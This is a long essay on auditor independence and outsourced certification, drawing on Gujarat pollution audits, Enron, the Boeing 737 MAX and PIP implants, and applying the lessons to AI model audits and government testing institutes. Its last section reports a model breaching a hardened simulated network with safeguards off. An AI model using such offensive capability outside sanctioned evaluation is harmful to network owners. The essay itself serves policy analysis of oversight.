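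An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when factories no longer choose or pay their auditors. False reports fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. After the Enron scandal, Congress let American companies keep paying their financial auditors and instead created a body to inspect the auditors' work.

### How Gujarat's audits worked before

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to get an outside audit every year, because the state's own inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. Each factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

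The rules looked strict. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. A factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in their study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Auditors were probably making up some readings without measuring anything. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them. Industry went to court to get the audits scrapped because the regulator did not follow up on the reports.

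### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. They chose 233 at random for a new system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
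- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

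Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that they might. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the repeat checks found that only 41% did. Auditors also put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

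Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory met the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore came from the new incentives, not from more honest firms joining. The new system did not end false reporting, since auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

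About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, puts the drop at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

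This pattern probably arose because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory, or cut off its power, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The size of the reduction in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system raised the average there, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction. Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think those readings were genuine, however. They tentatively put the benefit at $7,300 per factory and the cost at $1,300.

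### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the new system's parts, because every factory in that system got all of them. Testing each part separately would have needed a larger sample.

There is some evidence about why auditors became more accurate. The pollution they reported jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system if one of their readings at such a factory had recently been checked, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because audit firms working under both systems kept misreporting at factories that still hired them.

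Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without repeat checks, an assigned auditor could keep the generous fee and take a bribe as well. If clients still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even if some of the auditor's readings were checked. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to skip them.

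In January 2015 the regulator made random assignment and repeat checks permanent, according to 3ie, the nonprofit that supported the study. The experiment lasted only two years, and the effect could fade over a longer period if, for example, the people doing the repeat checks start colluding with the auditors.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem. An honest report will lose the client, whose future business is worth $20,000 in profit. A lenient report keeps the client, but someone may repeat the check, expose the auditor and impose a penalty. If the auditor cares only about money and a repeat check always exposes a false report, honesty pays when:

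chance of a repeat check × penalty > gain from leniency

| Gain from leniency | Chance of a repeat check | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 | Leniency |
| $20,000 | 50% | $50,000 | $25,000 | Honesty |
| $20,000 | 20% | $150,000 | $30,000 | Honesty |
| $5,000 | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 | Honesty |
| $2 million | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 | Leniency |
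| $2 million | 20% | $12 million | $2.4 million | Honesty |

With a 20% chance of a repeat check, a $50,000 penalty amounts to an expected loss of $10,000, which is too small to deter an auditor who gains $20,000 from leniency. A regulator could check more often or raise the penalty. It could also assign the auditor, who would then not lose business by reporting honestly. The $5,000 gain in the table is what an assigned auditor might still save by skipping some of the work. The company could offer a bribe, but the bribe would have to exceed $5,000 to make leniency worthwhile.

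Repeat checks rarely expose every false report. If they exposed only half, the expected penalty would halve, and the assigned auditor would gain exactly as much from leniency as from honesty.

Audit firms with large clients are the hardest to deter. If a firm has $2 million at stake and faces a 20% chance of a repeat check, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. A small audit firm would go bankrupt before paying that much, so raising the fine further would not deter it. The regulator would have to check more often or take away the client's power to dismiss the firm.

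### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy company, used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits, and went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account.

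Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had more to lose from a damaged reputation than from losing Enron as a client. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit depended on it far more than the firm did. Even when an auditor has many clients, the person making decisions about an audit may depend heavily on one of them.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents while Enron was coming under investigation. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The risk of losing the whole firm had not deterred the people working on the Enron account, perhaps because they did not expect anyone to find out.

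Until then, American accountants had largely regulated themselves, and the big firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review that Andersen published a few weeks after Enron went bankrupt.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, days after another Andersen client, WorldCom, went bankrupt. The Act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It took the choice of auditor away from executives and gave it to a committee of independent directors, though the company being audited still pays. It also made audit firms change the partner in charge of a company's audit every five years. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the SEC wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but this did not become law.

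### Inspecting the auditors

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that the SEC supervises. It is funded mainly by a compulsory fee on public companies, so an audit firm cannot punish a strict inspector by withholding payment. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Inspectors read the files from some of a firm's audits. They record a serious deficiency if the auditor did not gather enough evidence for its opinion, even if the company's accounts were correct.

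In 2020, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 12% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms. The rate rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* that the rate was 8% in 2025, with Deloitte and Ernst & Young at 5% and KPMG at 13%.

These figures are weak evidence of whether inspections improve audits, because the rate can rise when audits get worse, when inspectors become stricter, or when they pick riskier audits. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) calls the latest improvements "astonishing" and asks what explains them. The SEC replaced most of the board in January 2026, before the final reports came out in August. But a more lenient new board can't fully explain the improvements, because the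 previous board's acting chair had already described similar progress in 2025.

Better evidence comes from countries that kept American inspectors out. Foreign companies listed in the United States need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in those countries with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat finding that auditors behave better when someone may check their work.

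Investors also seem to trust inspected audits more. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after the inspections began.

Inspections work less well if the auditor knows where inspectors will look. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits due for inspection, then reworked some of the files. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

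### The oversight board in 2026

The PCAOB does not depend on audit firms for money, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, one of four members appointed in January 2026, is a retired Ernst & Young partner, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026). The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (2026), SEC Chairman Atkins called the cut an initial step in refocusing the board on its core mission. The board has approved a further cut, to $350 million for 2027, which still needs SEC approval (Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

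Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky audits. He says this could let them inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That could be a sensible use of a smaller budget, provided inspectors still choose some audits without the firms' help. Otherwise, inspectors could miss problems that the firms overlooked.

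The board has also proposed dropping a rule adopted in 2024 that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC has advertised jobs in a new group for Sarbanes-Oxley matters, which has led some to suspect that it plans to take over some of the board's work (CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair addresses the board’s credibility problem*).

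### Ways to pay for AI audits

The six AI companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors will choose and pay those auditors themselves, as Gujarat's factories once did. A body modeled on the PCAOB would inspect the auditors but leave that arrangement in place. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit of this kind, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. They also propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and people to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

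A pooled fund would go further. Suppose six developers pay a total of $60 million a year into it, each in proportion to its spending on computing power. A regulator spends $48 million on audits at fixed fees and $12 million on repeat checks. A developer pays the same whether its report is good or bad, and cannot save money by finding a cheaper auditor.

The regulator would also assign the auditors. A simple lottery could send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's computer security, so the regulator would first have to select auditors with the right skills and no business ties to the developer. Very few auditors may qualify. Learning how a developer works also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields such as financial auditing. But a longer assignment gives the auditor more time to become friendly with the company.

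*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, combines several of these ideas. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee AI auditors and, as a neutral intermediary, assign them to audits. Fees from AI companies that opt in would help pay for the system.

The scheme's weak point is probably that participation is voluntary. A company in the scheme could not dismiss a strict auditor, but it might be able to leave and stop paying its fee. If a few large developers supplied most of the money, the clearinghouse could come under pressure to assign lenient auditors. Requiring companies to commit for several years would help, and a compulsory fee like the one that funds the PCAOB would remove the problem. Neither measure would protect the clearinghouse from political pressure. The Federation of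 American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and the SEC's treatment of the PCAOB shows how quickly a government can reshape an oversight body.

Repeat checks would also be harder than in Gujarat, where two competent engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. Competent AI testers can disagree about how dangerous a model is, and the developer may have changed the model before the second test. The regulator could require the developer to keep a copy of the exact version the auditor examined. It could also have someone secretly plant a known flaw in a test copy and see whether the auditor reports it, which is similar to an approach Duflo and colleagues cite from economic theory. An auditor that missed obvious planted flaws would lose pay or accreditation.

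Honest reports would still change little if developers faced no consequences for bad ones. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because the regulator could shut off their electricity, while factories that expected only a warning letter polluted much as before.

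## Two failures of outsourced certification: the Boeing 737 MAX and PIP breast implants

Outside approval can fail even when nobody is looking for a lenient auditor. US law required the government to approve the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, and EU law required an outside certifier to approve the breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Both products were approved, but two 737 MAX crashes then killed 346 people, and hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants, many of which contained unapproved silicone.

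The regulator that approved the 737 MAX relied on Boeing's employees to do much of the checking. PIP's certifier was a separate company, but the law let it renew its approval for years without testing an implant.

### How Boeing employees work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every American airliner. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. But the law lets the FAA delegate much of its work to the manufacturer's employees, whom it called authorized representatives during the development of the MAX. Boeing paid these representatives, but they had to act for the FAA when they checked their colleagues' work.

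The FAA has delegated certification work in some form for over 50 years. The current system, which dates from 2005, lets it authorise a whole company, and a unit inside the company does the checking. The manufacturer draws up certification plans, and the FAA decides which parts of the work to do itself. It should keep anything new or critical to safety and delegate what is familiar and low-risk.

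In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Such a high share was normal, since in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The choice of tasks matters more than the total, and the FAA delegated the safety analysis of new flight-control software.

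### MCAS on its way through certification

Boeing was competing with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. The 737 sits low, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the plane handled when its nose pointed steeply upwards, and made a stall more likely. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves part of the tail to push the nose down.

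The plane had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the plane was flying normally, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. MCAS did this more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

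Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker. It used at least two sensors and moved the tail only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

The FAA missed the danger in the MAX version through a series of omissions, most of them small:

- **The simulator test.** In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required it.
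- **The description.** In June 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name inside the company but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. An authorized representative agreed.
- **The redesign.** On March 30, 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful MCAS. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the tail's stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. The new one also worked at low speed and could move it by 2.5 degrees. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew either.
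- **The safety analyses.** The FAA had kept for itself the approval of two analyses that covered MCAS. It handed the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because of errors, and in the same step let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the plane that March.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 planes on order and an option on 191 more.

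Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it said that its staff had told the FAA about the system many times, by name, and had called it new. It also said that it had told regulators about MCAS's expansion to low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the new version operating during test flights. The committee accepts that some of Boeing's material described MCAS as new, and that calling it "an addition to Speed Trim" was technically accurate.

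Both accounts can be largely true, because the information reached the FAA in pieces. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had given the information to separate groups that did not put it together, and that Boeing had not updated the certification plans after the redesign. The FAA's process produced 88 papers on particular issues with the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

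### What the representatives knew

Some of the authorized representatives saw the problem. In December 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if a sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down. These representatives had the relevant expertise, but they raised their doubts inside Boeing and not with the FAA.

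They may have had reasons to be cautious. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In 2017 Boeing discovered that a warning light meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of its new planes. A representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how Boeing had certified MCAS. Its draft report found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot. But the representatives broke no rule by staying silent about the simulator test, which should worry anyone designing a testing regime more than a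 clear case of fraud would.

Delegation was not the only cause of the crashes. A mechanic had fitted a faulty second-hand sensor to the Lion Air plane the day before it crashed. The crew on the plane's next flight had the same problem and survived because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit knew which switches to use. The captain did not record this for the crew of the flight that crashed.

It is also hard to know what the FAA would have done with fuller information. The international panel thought the FAA's engineers would probably have demanded a paper on MCAS, which would probably have exposed the danger. That seems likely, though knowing about the two crashes makes it easier to believe. FAA managers had overruled their experts in Boeing's favour on other matters, including lightning protection on the 787, so keeping the certification work inside the agency would not have guaranteed a strict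 decision.

### The reforms, and the powers Boeing got back

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but kept delegation. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that steer the plane without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve the individuals who act for it, and managers may not interfere with their work. For critical design features, the FAA must examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the decision on whether the design complies. These rules address much of what went wrong with MCAS.

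Boeing also lost the power to certify that each finished plane is fit to fly. The FAA took this over for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, the FAA restored the power for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, citing eight months of data showing consistent production quality (FAA, 2026).

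Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors was a sensible way to test whether Boeing could be trusted, and Funk reports that the two groups reached similar findings. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching and may be less careful once the comparison ends. The comparison also concerned how well Boeing builds its planes, so it is not evidence of how candidly Boeing would describe a new design.

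Government inspectors can miss things too. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA, not Boeing, had been issuing the final certificates for every MAX since 2019. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, argues that returning the task to Boeing will free inspectors to look for defects earlier in production. That is a good argument for defects like a missing bolt behind a wall panel, which is hidden by the time of the final inspection.

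### A certified factory with the wrong silicone

PIP's certifier was TÜV Rheinland, one of the German inspection companies that also test cars. PIP chose it from the private certifiers that EU countries had approved, which EU law calls notified bodies. (The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a role as well.)

Under the rules of the time, TÜV Rheinland examined the design file, in which PIP described the implant and its materials. It also audited PIP's quality system, the written procedures meant to make every implant match that design, and returned periodically to check that PIP was following them.

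The file described an approved medical silicone. From about 2001, PIP filled many of its implants with a much cheaper industrial gel that it mixed itself. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined, according to the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017).

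An announced visit to check procedures works reasonably well when a company is honest but disorganised. The auditor might find that staff had skipped a test or used an out-of-date form. It works badly against fraud, because the company can prepare. PIP received a letter announcing the visit, so it needed nothing like the software Volkswagen used to recognise emissions tests. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered employees to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland.

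PIP's purchase records might have revealed that it was using unapproved silicone. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants in a year, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of the approved silicone. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes, the other 20 must have come from somewhere else. An auditor could notice this by comparing the invoices with the production figures, without any laboratory tests. PIP could have forged invoices, but a certifier could have checked them against the supplier's sales figures.

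Surgeons eventually reported that an unusual number of PIP implants were rupturing. French health inspectors went to the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved gel, which TÜV Rheinland had not discovered in more than a decade of visits. A court in Marseille convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

### Who answers for a bad certificate?

PIP went bankrupt, so its victims sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received the implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. A German appeal court held that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious.

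This reasoning is rather circular, because a certifier that never looks at invoices or implants is unlikely to become suspicious. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The law used only the word "may" for unannounced visits. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps. The judges also held that certification exists to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients can claim damages from a certifier.

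Schmitt lost. Later in 2017 the German court found no warning signs that should have prompted TÜV Rheinland to do more.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held it liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed the judgment in 2015, France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. More than ten years after the fraud came to light, the certifier had lost in France and won in another country over the same work for the same factory.

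Liability gives a certifier a financial reason to look harder than the law requires. But a certifier that faces claims from hundreds of thousands of patients may refuse risky clients or charge much more, and an insurer may refuse to cover it. A clear list of checks is easier to price and enforce.

### What the 2017 rules changed

The EU adopted a new law on medical devices two months after the ruling, and most of it took effect in May 2021. It turned several of the checks that TÜV Rheinland could have made into duties:

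| Check | Rules that applied to PIP | 2017 law |
|---|---|---|
| Routine visits | "Periodically" | At least once a year |
| Unannounced visits | Optional | At least once every five years |
| Tests of products | Optional | Samples, as part of unannounced visits |
| Materials in the riskiest devices | No specific duty | Tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a comparison of quantities bought with devices made |

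The last of these matches PIP's fraud almost exactly. Under the law, experts from the European Commission and other member states also help assess the certifiers, so a certifier no longer answers to only one national authority.

An unannounced visit every five years is still infrequent. In 2013 the Commission had recommended at least one every three years. A company that started cheating just after a visit might have years before the next, although the threat of a visit at an unknown date may deter it. In Gujarat, the unannounced repeat checks usually came within weeks.

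Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. Under the stricter rules, fewer certifiers qualified and manufacturers waited longer for certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines because it feared that hospitals would run out of some devices.

### Why one remedy would not fix both

If TÜV Rheinland had certified the 737 MAX the way it certified PIP's implants, it would have had no Boeing employees on its team, but it would still have read the file Boeing supplied, which described MCAS badly. Unannounced factory visits would not have helped either, because the dangerous software was part of the approved design. The FAA needed to know what Boeing's engineers knew and to hear about the redesign when it happened.

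PIP's problem was almost the reverse of Boeing's. Its design file was fine, and a duty to disclose changes would have done little to stop a company committing fraud. Detecting the fraud required someone to open an implant or check the quantity of silicone.

An AI developer could cause either kind of failure. It could give a model new tools after an outside evaluation without telling the evaluators, much as Boeing gave MCAS more power. Or it could show an auditor excellent written procedures while customers use a version that never went through them.

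### The defence of delegation

Defenders of delegation point to the FAA's limited staff. Modern airliners are so complex that the people who understand a system best are usually those who built it, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. To do all the certification work itself, the FAA would need to compete with Boeing to hire many more engineers. If it could not hire enough, it might approve safer new designs more slowly and check them less well.

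The MCAS case partly supports this argument. Boeing's representatives asked the right questions about the sensor, which suggests that the right people had the expertise but lacked a duty to report. The 2020 law roughly matches that diagnosis.

But a regulator short of staff will also struggle to supervise its delegates. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no proper way to work out how many people it needed to do this, and that its oversight often turned up paperwork errors rather than serious risks. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that a reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in oversight by 60%. The unions had jobs to protect, but they were right to say that audits after the event were unlikely to find unsafe designs.

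Aviation's safety record is the best evidence for defenders of delegated certification. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. The FAA delegated certification work throughout this period, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

The record does not show that delegation made flying safer, because pilot training, air traffic control and crash investigation also improved. It also covers only deaths on American airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia to planes the FAA had certified. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argues that the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

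The record also took decades to build, and it covers aircraft that change slowly and whose crashes are investigated in public. A regulator that delegated the testing of AI models to their developers would have no such record to use in deciding which tasks were safe to hand over.

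## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

A regulator with too few engineers relies on the manufacturer's engineers, as the FAA did with Boeing. Britain and the United States have hired their own staff to test the most capable AI models. Both governments announced a testing institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Neither institute has the legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so they test what companies agree to show them.

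### Two institutes and their powers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was formed in 2023 from a taskforce that the government had set up earlier that year with £100 million. It is part of the science and technology ministry and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias or free speech.

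The Biden administration put the American institute inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. This was far less than the British institute's budget, though the two figures cover different periods. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), CAISI largely focused on national security risks and called itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

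By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the firm Scale published a test it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, which gave an AI developer a stake in a firm that helps the government write AI tests.

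Both institutes get models through voluntary agreements, and no law requires companies to take part. The American centre first signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. At first, most of the developers that had promised AISI access at Bletchley Park were slow to provide it. AISI now receives some models before release, with the developer's safety filters switched off.

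### The White House and vetting

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order on vetting new models. As Hatheway describes the plan, a working group of officials and industry executives would develop ways for the government to see models before the public did. One option put the National Security Agency, the White House's cyber office and the director of national intelligence in charge of the reviews. A bad review would not necessarily have blocked a release.

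Hatheway objects that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that companies should not help design their own review. The first objection is stronger, because any workable scheme needs technical advice from the people who built the models. Intelligence agencies have staff with security clearances who understand hacking, but the agencies might want to use a model that is good at it, and may prefer to keep what they learn to themselves.

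The measures the White House has announced since then, from the September accord to the December agreement on auditors, also depend on the companies' consent.

Chris Fall, the director of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the Associated Press found that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The same investigation described the centre as "tiny", without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

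In June the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Other bills would give it licensing powers. A president would find it harder to close or redirect a centre that exists by statute, though the PCAOB's statutory basis did not stop the SEC from replacing most of its board within a month.

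### One test, from access to publication

AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows what a public tester can do when a company cooperates. AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, building harder tests as the models improved. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a series of harder networks and called the hardest one Zero Energy.

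*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in AISI's earlier networks, the builders left no weak path for the model to find. They also followed many of the usual practices for defending a network, so a model could succeed only by finding a route they had missed.

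OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and AISI tested it from November 10 to 13. AISI also tested two older OpenAI models.

| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

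The conditions favoured the models in some ways. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A real company's security staff might well notice an intruder over 15 hours. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were also off, so the results are closer to what someone could do with stolen model weights, or by getting around the safeguards, than to what an ordinary customer could do.

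AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. A model meets OpenAI's definition of "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. A test on one simulated network is decent evidence of a model's ability to attack a well-defended target, but weak evidence of how it would perform against many real systems. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol is useful evidence because OpenAI had rated that model one level lower, at "High", so the test separated the models in the same way as the ratings.

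An outside test would have been more useful if OpenAI had rated the model too low. Still, people suspect AI companies of talking up the dangers of their products to advertise them. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators asked whether that summer's security incidents were a publicity stunt. Government testers are well placed to address that suspicion because they have nothing to sell.

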